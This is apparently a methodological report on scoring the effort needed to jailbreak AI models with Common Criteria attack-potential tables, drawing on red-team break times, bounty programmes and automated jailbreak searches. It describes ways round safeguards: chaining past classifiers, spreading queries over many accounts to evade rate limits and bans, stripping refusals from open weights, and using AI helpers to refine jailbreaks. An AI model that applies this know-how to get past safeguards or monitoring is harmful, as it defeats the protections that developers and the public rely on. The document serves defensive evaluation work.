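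When a model has layered safeguards, the evaluator should score the complete jailbreak path, not each layer separately. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, slides for an industry group that certifies secure devices, discusses an attack that chained four weaknesses in a phone's protected software. Each weakness scored only 6 to 8 points for the work of finding it, and he notes that the smart card method doesn't really consider attacks in several parts. Suppose that getting past the model's refusals, the input classifier and the output classifier takes two weeks each. Each step alone scores 2 for time, but the full path takes six weeks, which scores 7. Expertise counts once, at the highest level that any step requires.

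### Expertise

A person can be good at jailbreaking and know nothing about chemistry, or the reverse. Anthropic's draft severity scale separates skill with language models from skill in the harmful field, and O'Donoghue distinguishes general skill in software analysis from experience with a particular type of product. The Common Criteria table covers both kinds of skill in one row, though its "multiple experts" level would fit an attack that needs a virologist for one step and a jailbreak specialist for another.

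Field expertise should count only if the jailbreak needs it. Under a strict success criterion the answers are reliable, so a layman can use them without checking. If a jailbreak returns a mixture of right and wrong answers, someone has to pick out the right ones, and that person's expertise should count toward the score. The target does not include what the attacker does with the answers afterwards, in a laboratory or on someone's network.

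*Securing Educational LLMs* (2025) uses a coarser scale. It rates the complexity of an attack on a language model as high if the attacker needs specialised skills or tools, or in-depth knowledge of the model, and as low otherwise. This puts attacks that need a skilled outsider in the same class as attacks that need an unskilled insider, although a company would defend against them quite differently.

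*Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gives a clear example of the lowest level. Low-skill attackers got past the safeguards 98 to 100 per cent of the time, and a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor worked unchanged. Copying is less likely to work on better-maintained services, because companies block widely circulated prompts. When copying fails, someone has to adapt a known technique, which is a fair description of a proficient attacker, while an expert can devise a new one.

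Timm and colleagues' experiment shows how much experience helps an attacker. They combined known techniques at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, of which 63 (about 6 per cent) were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 (about 2 per cent) against Gemini 3.1 Pro. One experienced red-teamer then put together 500 more, of which 385 (77 per cent) were universal against Grok and 231 (about 46 per cent) against Gemini. But the rating depends on the minimum an attacker needs, and random search was enough against these two models. Neither approach found anything against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

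### Knowledge of the target

Most published jailbreaks need no inside information, so they score 0 for knowledge of the target. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), for example, assumes an attacker who knows general jailbreak techniques but not the model's architecture, parameters or training, and who sees only its text output.

The same kind of information can score differently from one company to another. Some developers keep the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) confidential, but Anthropic publishes its own, so it counts as public. Anthropic has also published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block, from which attackers can learn roughly where the boundary lies. Details that a developer shares with outside testers under a non-disclosure agreement would be restricted. The classifiers' thresholds and training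 data would normally be sensitive, and a closed model's weights (its learned numbers) would normally be critical.

An attacker may not need a closed model's weights if they can study a different model. In CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a guest described jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked directly on leading commercial systems. Such an attack scores 0 for knowledge because anyone can download the open-weight model.

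### Window of opportunity

For a hosted model, an attacker can use an account instead of a copy of the product. Prolonged access raises the risk of detection, especially with a chatbot whose operator sees every request and can watch for repeatedly blocked requests.

Automated searches can involve many requests. Testers of one of Cunningham and colleagues' classifier systems found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. People in an organised test presumably don't have to worry much about losing their accounts, so the evaluator must estimate what the same search would require from someone who does.

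Suppose an attack needs 100,000 queries and the service allows each account 1,000 a day. Counting only the search, one account would need 100 days, which scores 13 for time and 10 for opportunity, a total of 23. Twenty accounts would finish in five days, which scores 1 for time and 4 for opportunity, a total of 5. If accounts are free, the attacker will use twenty, so query limits do little by themselves.

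Identity checks change this. One simple rule would be to raise opportunity by one level if every account needs a checked identity. The search with twenty accounts then scores 11, and no other way of dividing the work brings the total below 10, the minimum for Enhanced-Basic. Bans have a similar effect because they increase the number of accounts an attack uses up. But the table's top level starts at 100 copies, so an attack that uses up 100 accounts gets the same level as one that uses up 10,000.

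A company cannot claim that its monitoring makes an attack on a public chatbot impossible. The patrol argument fails for any product open to remote access, and a banned user can come back under another name. The claim might be plausible for a service that admits only approved organisations and reviews their use daily.

### Open weights

An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. The attacker runs it on a private machine, where the developer cannot ban an account, limit queries or monitor use. That counts as unlimited access, which scores 0 for opportunity. Knowledge of the weights also scores 0, instead of as much as 11.

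The safeguards are weaker too. According to the UK institute, basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and the attacker can disable any additional monitoring. The developer can't patch a copy that someone else holds. A company may also host the same model behind good classifiers, but those classifiers add nothing to the score of an attacker who can download the model.

Time, expertise and equipment still count. A proficient person who spends a few days removing the refusals with ordinary equipment would score 4, which is too low to pass any level of the standard. Someone who downloads a copy that others have already altered would score 0, provided they can run it. A developer who wants a higher score has to make the harmful knowledge itself hard to recover. The UK institute reports early evidence that leaving certain data out of training can keep a model from learning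 harmful skills while preserving useful ones, though it is unclear how well this works in practice. An attacker would then have to supply the missing expertise or retrain the model, which would add points in other rows of the table.

Releasing a model's weights removes most of the opportunity points rather than all of them, because some developers release weights only to approved applicants, at least at first. The opportunity score then depends on how hard it is to get a copy, and it will fall to 0 once copies circulate.

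### Equipment, and AI models that search for jailbreaks

Many jailbreaks need only a browser, but others need scripts that send thousands of prompts, a rented graphics card or another AI model. The smart card scheme's rough price limits, which O'Donoghue quotes, are less than €10,000 for standard equipment and more than €200,000 for bespoke equipment. By that measure, much of the automated searching so far has used standard equipment. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of its tests, puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and someone who has to write a comparable program needs specialised equipment.

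It is less clear which factor should cover an AI model that writes jailbreaks, reads the target's replies and tries again. It could count as equipment, because it is software that anyone can buy or download and the expertise row concerns what people know. *Diagnose Before You Refine* describes an attack in which a second model writes and refines the prompts and a third program judges the replies. The person needs to know what to ask for and have a general idea of jailbreaking. Annex B's exception for freely distributed attack tools also supports treating the model as equipment.

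The case for expertise is that the helper works out why an attempt failed and what to change, and the table gives 3 or 6 points for that judgement when a person supplies it. If the evaluator counts a downloadable helper as standard equipment and its user as a layman, an attack that once scored 6 scores 0, though the same thinking went into it. Another possibility is the time factor, under which O'Donoghue's slides list "agentic AI" as a new topic, presumably because an AI agent can shorten the work.

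Evidence from well-defended systems suggests that attackers with automated tools still need skill. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside their bounty programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the system that had survived it. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Zhu and colleagues ran it against Anthropic's classifiers, and it got past them 92 to 100 per cent of the time while reducing the strongest model's performance by only 2 per cent. These were specialists using methods that specialists had developed, as was the British red team in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which wore down one model with thousands of prompts from a custom algorithm.

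The better rule is to count the AI model as equipment and score separately whatever skill its operator still needs. The rating measures what an attacker must bring, and an attacker who can get expert judgement from a model doesn't need to have it themselves. This rule also avoids counting the same ability twice, once as expertise and once as equipment. A general chatbot or a free model that will do the job is standard equipment. A model that someone has trained specially to attack other models, as the CyberScoop guest described, is bespoke until its owner releases it. Whether a model will comply also matters. Timm and colleagues had to use open-weight models just to rate their test requests, because commercial models often refused.

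Under this rule, as general models improve, tasks that needed a proficient or expert attacker will be rated layman, and the score of an unchanged jailbreak against an unchanged target will fall. The evaluator should therefore record which helper models were available on the date of the score. If the trend continues, the expertise row may stop distinguishing between attacks on weaker systems, and more of the score for a hosted service will depend on access to the service.

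### Proposed anchors

| Factor | Points | Anchor for a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time (person-hours, plus any unavoidable waiting for machines) | 0 | Up to 8 hours |
| | 1 | Up to 40 hours |
| | 2 | Up to 80 hours |
| | 4 | Up to 170 hours, about a month |
| | 7, 10, 13, 15, 17 | Up to two, three, four, five or six months, at 170 hours a month |
| | 19 | More than six months |
| Expertise | 0 | Follows published instructions or runs a tool that needs no skill |
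| | 3 | Has practice with jailbreaks and can adapt known techniques |
| | 6 | Can devise new techniques against layered safeguards, or is an expert in the harmful field if the jailbreak needs one |
| | 8 | Separate steps need a jailbreak expert and an expert in the harmful field |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | Papers, forum posts, published system prompts and policies, open weights |
| | 3 | Details that the developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement |
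| | 7 | Classifier thresholds, design and training data that stay within a team |
| | 11 | Weights of a closed model or its classifiers |
| Window of opportunity (one level higher if each account needs a checked identity) | 0 | The attacker holds a copy, or accounts are free and nobody acts on blocked requests |
| | 1 | Less than a day of use and fewer than 10 accounts |
| | 4 | Less than a month of use and fewer than 100 accounts |
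| | 10 | A month or more, 100 accounts or more, or access only for approved customers |
| | Not possible | Access ends before the attack can finish, and the attacker cannot return |
| Equipment | 0 | Browser, free scripts, general chatbot or downloadable model as helper |
| | 4 | Search program that the attacker must build, or computing worth more than about €10,000 |
| | 7 | Attack model trained for the purpose, tool under restricted distribution, or computing worth more than about €200,000 |
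| | 9 | Different bespoke tools for separate steps |

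## Measuring how much effort a jailbreak takes

An evaluator needs a number of hours to fill in the time row, but few organisations publish one. The most useful figures come from the British government's red team, which has spent two years attacking the models of most leading developers.

### Times from the British red team

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first. Breaking the second took more than seven hours of expert work and required a new universal jailbreak. Both tests used requests for help with biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended categories. The institute estimated that the second system took about 40 times as much effort to break.

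That ratio compares two kinds of work. The ten minutes for the first system exclude the time spent discovering the attack, which someone else had already published, while the seven hours for the second include discovery. If the first developer had blocked that one public attack, its system might have lasted another ten minutes or another five hours. It is safer to conclude that the second developer had blocked the known attacks that the team tried, and that a specialist could still find a new one within a working day.

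The institute also used two standards of success. In this comparison, it counted a high rate of compliance with forbidden requests as success, but it cautions that compliance doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. When it compared providers, request types and forms of access, it required answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Times measured under the two standards therefore aren't directly comparable.

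Jailbreak times differ widely between systems of about the same age. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, said in *State of Jailbreaks* that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. The gap between request types on a single model was wider still, as in the earlier example of five hours against ten minutes. Open-weight models took about as long to jailbreak as the least defended hosted ones.

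The UK AI Security Institute found little relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks. It used attacks from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan, and compared how well each model resisted them with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness. The institute attributes most of the rest to how much effort companies put into their defences. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if its developer doesn't improve the defences to match. The competition data are success rates rather than hours, so they don't rule out a closer link between capability and break time, but they give evaluators no reason to expect that they can estimate a new model's break time from its general ability.

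Fewer figures are available from 2026. In May, The Star reported that Davies's team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Comparing this with the seven hours from 2025 doesn't show whether safeguards have improved, because the two figures cover different kinds of request and the attackers have changed too. Davies said in his talk that his team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders made progress, so a break time that stays at six hours for a year could mean that both sides improved at the same rate. The number of people who worked on the attack is also unclear. Five people working for six hours would be 30 person-hours.

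In 2025, the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported the share of malicious requests they answered. Evaluators can use that share to compare models, but it doesn't measure how many hours a jailbreak takes, which they need for the rating.

### Bounties and paid red-teaming

The largest published totals of human jailbreaking effort come from Anthropic's tests of the classifiers that guard its models against requests about chemical and biological weapons.

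| Test | Attackers | Estimated effort | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty on a prototype, published January 2025 | 183 active, of 405 invited | More than 3,000 hours | None |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 339 | About 3,700 hours | One |
| Testing of the successor system, published 2026 | Paid red-teamers | More than 1,700 hours | None |

The target was different each time. The prototype that withstood the first bounty refused too many harmless requests to be a usable product, and Anthropic used a less restrictive version for the public challenge. Four people completed all eight levels of that challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

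These totals are much larger than the British team's seven hours, partly because Anthropic's classifiers were among the strongest defences available and partly because the organisations counted effort differently. The first bounty averaged about 16 hours per active participant and the public challenge about 11, so a typical participant probably spent one or two working days on the problem, far less than 3,000 hours.

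The successor system withstood the bounty, but outside experts using automated tools broke it. The bounty total measured the hours its participants spent using the methods they had, so it can be far from the effort a capable attacker needs.

### Machine hours, attempts and dollars

Companies increasingly automate the search for jailbreaks and report how much computing they used. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, where one GPU-hour is an hour of work by an Nvidia A100 graphics chip or its equivalent. A thousand A100s would take about a month to do this much work. Because the figure covers a whole testing programme, an evaluator scoring an attack would need to know how much computing the programme had used when it found its first working jailbreak, and how much of the rest was used to confirm fixes.

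Another option is to count attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which automated attackers converse with the model and adapt their approach to its answers. For a budget of *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI reports the success rate for a range of budgets, which shows how quickly the model's resistance falls as an attacker keeps trying. This is close to the information needed for an attack potential rating, although OpenAI tested the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in use.

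The same document shows how a test can favour the newer model. OpenAI built a fixed set of prompts by having attacker models try to jailbreak its earlier models. Those earlier models then scored worse on the set than GPT-6 Astra, as OpenAI expected, because the prompts were designed to break them. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which guards against the new model doing well only because it had trained on similar attacks. But GPT-6 Astra still has the advantage that the prompts were designed to break other models. An evaluator who wants to compare the effort needed to jailbreak two models has to run new attacks against each one.

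Timm and colleagues convert effort into money. They model an attacker who tries ready-made jailbreaks one at a time. The attacker first tests each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the rest on about a hundred. The method raises the expected cost when working jailbreaks are near-copies of each other, because ten small variations on one idea are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated jailbreaks.

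The cost of finding a jailbreak depends heavily on how the attacker tests candidates. Across five categories of harm, the median cost of finding a universal jailbreak was $164 for Grok 4.5 and $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skipped the quick test and ran every candidate on the full set would pay $925 for Grok 4.5 and about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, six to eight times as much for the same jailbreaks. Attack potential depends on the cheapest route, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

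### How to run the measurement

Suppose a laboratory wants a break time that another laboratory could reproduce. It has to fix several things before the clock starts.

The measured effort depends partly on who attacks. The British figures are for specialists, and the UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a comparable attack. It doesn't estimate how much longer, and applying a standard multiplier would be wrong. A better design uses separate groups, such as people who have never jailbroken a model, people with some practice and full-time red-teamers. Each group then supplies the hours for its own level in the expertise row. The laboratory should also record how it chose the participants, because bounty volunteers may be keener than the average customer and less skilled than a professional team.

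Starting knowledge matters about as much. The laboratory should record whether the testers knew of attacks on the previous version, brought their own software or had heard from the developer how the classifiers work. Repeated testing makes starting knowledge harder to control. A developer usually fixes the jailbreaks that a red team reports and asks the team to try again. In the second round the target is stronger and the testers know it better, so the times from the two rounds don't measure the same thing.

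The laboratory must also decide when teams should stop, and report the teams that failed. Suppose a system takes an average of 20 hours to break, with the same chance of success in every hour, and each team gives up after ten. About 39 per cent of teams will succeed, in an average of about 4.6 hours. A laboratory that publishes only the successful times will understate the difficulty by a factor of more than four. Dividing all the hours worked, including those of the teams that failed, by the number of breaks corrects this. With ten teams, four breaks and about 78 hours in total, the estimate is just under 20 hours, close to the true average.

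Finally, the laboratory has to break the system more than once. The next table gives the range that probably contains the true average break time, as a multiple of the laboratory's observed average. It assumes that break times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of success is the same in every hour of work.

| Number of breaks observed | 95 per cent range for the true average |
|---|---|
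| 1 | 0.27 to 39.5 times the observed time |
| 5 | 0.49 to 3.1 times the observed average |
| 20 | 0.67 to 1.6 times the observed average |

One seven-hour break is therefore consistent with a true average anywhere from two hours to more than eleven days of continuous work. If the British team attacked each of its two systems once, the true ratio between them could be anywhere from about 1.1 to about 1,600. The second system was probably harder to break, but 40 is only a rough estimate of the ratio. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones.

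Twenty independent breaks would be expensive, and each tester can discover a given jailbreak only once. A laboratory could reasonably settle for about five teams that work separately without sharing findings, and publish each team's time. The verdict depends on the easiest attack, so the fastest time should appear next to the average. The number of teams should appear too, because the fastest of five will tend to be quicker than the fastest of two.

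### When nobody breaks the system

For the strongest systems, the usual result is a number of hours without a break. The exponential model gives this a definite meaning. If the average time to a break is *m* hours, the chance that a system survives *H* hours of attack is e^(−*H*/*m*). The smaller *m* is, the less likely it is that the system would have lasted so long. To find a lower limit, one asks which value of *m* would make the survival just 5 per cent likely:

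e^(−*H*/*m*) = 0.05, so *m* = *H* / ln 20 ≈ *H* / 3.

If testers work for 300 hours without success, the laboratory can state with 95 per cent confidence that the average break time is at least 100 hours, a calculation known as the rule of three. After one success in *H* hours, this lower limit falls to about *H*/4.7, so the 3,700 hours of Anthropic's public challenge would support an average of at least 780 hours.

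Supporting a longer claim in this way takes more testing. To claim that a jailbreak takes six months of work, or 1,020 hours at 170 hours a month, a laboratory needs about 3,060 hours of testing without a successful jailbreak, roughly as many hours as Anthropic's first bounty involved.

Timm and colleagues apply the same rule to money. Their search did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they conclude with 95 per cent confidence that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak for either model, if one exists. This figure reflects the limit of what the test could detect and doesn't measure how strong the models are. The bound is also $14,200 for biological requests to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the search broke cheaply in every other category.

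The bound also applies only to the attacks in the search. Timm and colleagues combined fixed versions of 67 published or adapted techniques and left out methods that adjust to the target's replies. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card reports that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 was released, some of them within hours. These jailbreaks supported long hacking tasks and seemed to leave the model's skill intact. OpenAI reproduced and fixed them, so they may not have worked on the released model that FAR.AI tested, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones. So $14,200 may be far too high for a specialist who uses adaptive methods.

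Grading errors can also produce a count of zero jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues' automated graders missed 20 of 60 real successes on biological requests. If the misses were random, even a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would appear to work on only about 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent needed to count as universal. The misses can't have been entirely random, since the same graders passed ten biological jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding no biological jailbreaks is weaker evidence than finding no hacking jailbreaks, because the graders missed only five of 44 real successes on hacking requests.

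### Why pooled hours mislead

The rule of three treats every hour as equivalent, whoever works it and however long they have already worked. This assumption fits light bulbs that fail at random much better than it fits people, who learn as they go.

Suppose a jailbreak takes any competent person exactly 40 hours to work out. A company invites 100 competent people, and each gives up after 30 hours. The company has then logged 3,000 hours without a successful jailbreak, so the rule gives an average of at least 1,000 hours. The true figure is 40 hours, which the test missed because everyone stopped 10 hours too early.

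Differences in skill cause a similar error. If only five of the 100 people have any real chance of success, only their 150 hours count, and the bound for people like them is 50 hours. Participants may also all spend their first day on the same well-known prompts, so the hundredth person's day adds little to the first person's. Timm and colleagues discount near-copies among jailbreaks for much the same reason, but bounty totals usually aren't corrected for overlap between participants.

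*A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) drew on experiments in which students attacked a university computer system. It proposed that attackers pass through three phases. In the learning phase, they find out how the system works and rarely succeed. In the standard attack phase, they try known methods and succeed much more often. Once those methods run out, they enter an innovative phase, where they have to invent new ones and have a low chance of success. During the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, so Jonsson and Olovsson suggested that the ordinary mathematics of reliability could apply to security.

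The result supports the exponential model for an experienced person working through known attacks, but not for beginners or people who have exhausted the known attacks. The British team's ten-minute break belongs in the standard phase and its seven-hour break in the innovative one. Known attacks mostly no longer work on well-defended AI models, so the exponential model is least well supported for the systems whose developers most want to quote thousands of hours. Jonsson and Olovsson's attackers also found further breaches in one system, whereas a jailbreak test usually ends at the first.

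Evaluators could check the assumption that every attempt has the same chance of a break by plotting the logarithm of the defender's success rate against the number of attempts. If the assumption holds, the plot is a straight line. OpenAI's attempt budgets produce the right kind of data for this plot. A line that flattens would suggest a mixture of easy and hard requests, or of good and bad attackers, and a line that steepens would suggest that attackers are learning.

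A weaker claim avoids the assumption. If 20 teams of similar skill each spend 40 hours and all fail, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that at most 14 per cent of such teams would succeed within 40 hours. (If a larger share would succeed, the probability of 20 failures in a row would be below 5 per cent.) This claim doesn't cover attacks longer than 40 hours. The exponential model would turn the same 800 hours into an average time to success of at least 267 hours, which sounds more impressive but is extrapolated from teams that never worked longer than 40. The weaker claim is more useful for an attack potential rating because the evaluator can read it as "a team at this level, given a week, will probably fail".

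A bounty result should always include the hours per person as well as the total. Anthropic's first bounty suggests that at most 1.6 per cent of people like its active participants would find a universal jailbreak in the time those participants spent. That is a good result against casual attackers, but it is little evidence about what a group prepared to work full time for three months could do.

### Converting the tester's hours

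Even a careful measurement gives the time a test team took, but the score is about an attacker outside the team. Smart card laboratories have dealt with this difference for years, and their rules are in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024).

According to the document, a competent laboratory is expected to spend about three person-months testing a new chip against the strongest attackers, and an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months on an attack. The evaluator must then estimate how long the easiest attack path would take to carry out, which may differ from the time the laboratory spent. The evaluator can therefore assign a longer time, within limits, to an attack that the team worked on for three months.

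The laboratory may use the highest time band, more than four months, only if it has identified an attack path and has well-understood results from which it can calculate how the time grows for the actual product. Intuition or a chance success isn't enough. If the developer disputes the calculation, the laboratory has to do extra tests, and it can't use time set aside for other attacks. If they still disagree, the certification body decides.

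For jailbreaks, the rule would allow evaluators to extrapolate from a working attack but not from a failed search. Suppose a team breaks a chatbot with 60,000 automated queries on a test connection that has no usage limit. If customers may send only 1,000 queries a day, the evaluator can calculate that the attack would take one account 60 days, and can test the calculation by running part of the attack under the limit. But if the team has tried for 300 hours and found nothing, it has no attack path to extrapolate from, so it can't write "probably six months" just because the safeguards felt strong. It can report only that it found no attack within its effort, along with the team's skill and the hours each person spent.

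The other rule is that the rating must reflect the difficulty of the entire attack path as if outsiders had carried it out. A laboratory that has tested similar chips may have procedures and software that nobody else has, and it must not treat these as available to everyone. The Joint Interpretation Library requires time and expertise to be taken into account when an attack builds on an earlier evaluation, but it gives no general formula.

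This matters a lot for jailbreaks because the people who publish break times tend to be the best equipped. If a red team breaks a new model in six hours with a search program that took it four months to build, an outsider without the program needs closer to four months. If the team has published the program, six hours is about right for an outsider too. The ten-minute British break needs less adjustment because the weakness was already public, so an outsider could have looked it up, though perhaps not as quickly.

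The total should include hours spent on dead ends, because an outsider can't know in advance which ideas will fail. The evaluator can leave out hours that only the test required, such as waiting for the developer to restore access or writing up the results.

A laboratory can also replace part of the estimate with a second measurement by giving the target to a few capable testers who haven't worked there and letting them use only public tools. Their hours would directly measure an outsider's effort, and the difference between their time and the in-house team's would show how much time the private tools saved. If the outsiders fail within their allotted time, the laboratory still learns that the in-house figure is too low for them, and it can report both results.

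## Worked scores for two tested systems and a harder attack

The UK AI Security Institute's two break times can go into the points table of Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), with the proposed anchors as a guide to each level. Neither the institute nor any certifier has rated these systems. The institute doesn't name the models and leaves out some facts an evaluator would need, so the totals illustrate the method and don't rate the products.

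### Ten minutes and seven hours

| Factor | First system, ten minutes | Second system, over seven hours |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0: less than a working day | 0: still less than a working day |
| Expertise | 3 or 6: the attacker had to choose a known attack and make it work | 6: the attacker had to devise a new universal jailbreak |
| Knowledge of the target | 0: the weakness was public | 0: the institute mentions no inside information |
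| Window of opportunity | 0: a few minutes on a service that anyone can use | 0: the same, if nobody acts on blocked requests |
| Equipment | 0: the institute mentions none | 0: the institute mentions none |
| Total | 3 to 6, Basic | 6, Basic |

Neither total reaches 10, so neither system meets any AVA_VAN level.

Expertise is the main choice in the first column. The rating concerns the least skilled person who could have carried out the attack, so the fact that an expert did it doesn't by itself justify 6 points. That person only had to pick the right published attack and get it to work across a range of biological requests. This takes some practice, so 3 seems the better score. A score of 6 would be right if the public description was so thin that only a specialist could turn it into a working attack. If the attacker could have copied a prompt word for word, a layman could have done it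 and the total would be 0.

The zero for opportunity in the second column is less certain. Seven hours of trial and error would probably produce many blocked requests. If the company watches for them and closes accounts, access rates as "easy" instead of "unlimited", and the total becomes 7.

The equipment score could change the verdict, unlike the difference between ten minutes and seven hours. The institute doesn't report what software its team used. If the attack depended on a search program that an outsider would have to write, the equipment is specialised and the total rises to 10. The second system would then be Enhanced-Basic and meet AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2. This is realistic, since The Star describes the same team using a custom algorithm against another model.

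The second score might also be lower for a less skilled attacker, even though a layman would probably need far longer than an expert. If a layman needed 20 times as long, or about 140 hours, the attack would score 4 for time and 0 for expertise, which is less than the expert's 6. The expert's route has the lowest score only if a layman would need more than a month and a proficient attacker more than two weeks.

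### The floor in the time scale

The second system took about 40 times as much effort to break, but its score is at most 3 points higher. All of that difference comes from expertise. If the evaluator also gives the first attack 6 points for expertise, the totals are equal.

The time row gives 0 points to anything up to one day, so the difference doesn't affect the time score. The gap between request types in *State of Jailbreaks* doesn't affect it either, and the six-hour attack on ChatGPT also scores 0 for time.

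The steps above the lowest rating are also wide. The next table shows how long an expert would have to work to reach each rating, assuming public information, unlimited access, standard equipment and 170 working hours per month.

| Expert's working time | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 80 hours | 6 to 8 | Basic |
| 80 to 340 hours | 10 to 13 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 340 to 680 hours | 16 to 19 | Moderate |
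| 680 to 1,020 hours | 21 to 23 | High |
| More than 1,020 hours | 25 | Beyond High |

The second developer would need safeguards that last more than eleven times as long before effort alone lifted its system out of Basic.

The floor makes sense for a smart card or a firewall, since few buyers would want one that an attacker could break in an afternoon. It suits chatbots less well, because many have published break times of under a day. A developer that raises the break time from ten minutes to seven hours has probably stopped a lot of casual misuse, but the score barely changes.

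### An invented two-month attack

To illustrate the upper part of the scale, suppose an expert finds a universal jailbreak for a hosted chatbot in eight weeks of full-time work, or 320 hours. The expert spends the first six weeks writing a search program and trying out ideas on downloadable models, and the last two weeks attacking the chatbot itself. The company closes accounts that send suspicious requests, and the expert loses 40 accounts.

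The 320 hours fall between one and two months, which scores 7. The expert had to devise a new technique against layered safeguards, which scores 6. Everything the expert knew about the chatbot came from published papers and policies, which scores 0. Two weeks of access and 40 accounts count as moderate opportunity, which scores 4. A search program the attacker has to build counts as specialised equipment, which also scores 4. The total is 21, so the attack is rated High.

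If this is the easiest attack that works, the chatbot meets AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.4 and fails AVA_VAN.5. Annex B's example of a failed product has the same total.

The score depends heavily on where the expert did the work. If the expert had to work on the live chatbot for all eight weeks, the attack would score 10 for opportunity instead of 4, even with a single account. The total would be 27, which is Beyond High and enough for AVA_VAN.5, although the hours and skill are the same. A laboratory therefore needs to log when its testers used the service as well as their total hours.

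### Changing one judgement at a time

An evaluator could reasonably disagree with several of these entries. The next table changes one of them at a time by one level and keeps the rest fixed.

| Changed entry | New total | New rating |
|---|---|---|
| Time: between two weeks and a month | 18 | Moderate |
| Time: between two and three months | 24 | High |
| Expertise: proficient | 18 | Moderate |
| Expertise: multiple experts | 23 | High |
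| Knowledge: restricted | 24 | High |
| Opportunity: easy | 18 | Moderate |
| Opportunity: difficult | 27 | Beyond High |
| Equipment: standard | 17 | Moderate |
| Equipment: bespoke | 24 | High |

Every downward change takes the attack out of High, and the chatbot then no longer meets AVA_VAN.4. The score of 21 is only two points above the top of the Moderate band, and the smallest downward step in any row is three points. Only one of the upward changes crosses a band. Overrating any one of the four non-zero entries by a level would therefore produce a false pass at AVA_VAN.4.

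The CEM allows intermediate values, so evaluators can agree on every fact and still give different ratings. If the expert had used up 20 accounts instead of 40, the evaluator could choose 2 or 3 points for opportunity. With 2 points the total would be 19 (Moderate), and with 3 it would be 20 (High).

More than one entry could also be wrong at once. If each of the four non-zero entries might be one level too high, correct or one level too low, there are 81 possible combinations. Of these, 29 rate the attack High, 24 Moderate and 22 Beyond High, and the other six fall below Moderate. Counting them equally exaggerates the uncertainty, because evaluators presumably get most entries right. But a report that gives only "High, 21 points" leaves out how easily the rating could change. An evaluator could show this by listing each single change that would alter the rating.

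The ratings of the two tested systems are less sensitive to raising a single entry by one level. If the first system scores 3, it stays Basic whichever entry is raised. The second leaves Basic only if the evaluator raises the equipment entry to specialised.

### A finer time scale

One way to address the floor is to add steps within the first day. The scale below does this and, to make room, adds three points to the score for every longer time. It is only an illustration, and no standards body has adopted it.

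| Working time | Points in CEM:2022 | Points on the finer scale |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 1 hour | 0 | 1 |
| Up to 4 hours | 0 | 2 |
| Up to 8 hours | 0 | 3 |
| Up to 40 hours | 1 | 4 |
| Up to 80 hours | 2 | 5 |
| Up to 170 hours | 4 | 7 |
| Up to 340 hours | 7 | 10 |
| Longer | 10 to 19 | 13 to 22 |

If the first system scores 3 for expertise, its total is still 3, while the second system's total rises from 6 to 9. The gap between them doubles from 3 points to 6, and half of it now comes from time. A developer that increased the time needed to break its safeguards from 30 minutes to five hours would gain two points, compared with none under the current table. The two-month attack scores 24 and stays High.

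Totals on the finer scale no longer mean the same as those of certified products. If an expert with public information, unlimited access and standard equipment needs three days to break a firewall, the firewall scores 7 and fails every level. A chatbot that took the same effort to break would score 10 on the finer scale and meet AVA_VAN.2.

Raising the bands by three points doesn't solve this. An attack that takes an expert ten minutes with specialised equipment scores 10 on both scales, which is Enhanced-Basic today. If the Enhanced-Basic band started at 13, the attack would be rated Basic, and a product that now passes AVA_VAN.2 despite being vulnerable to it would fail.

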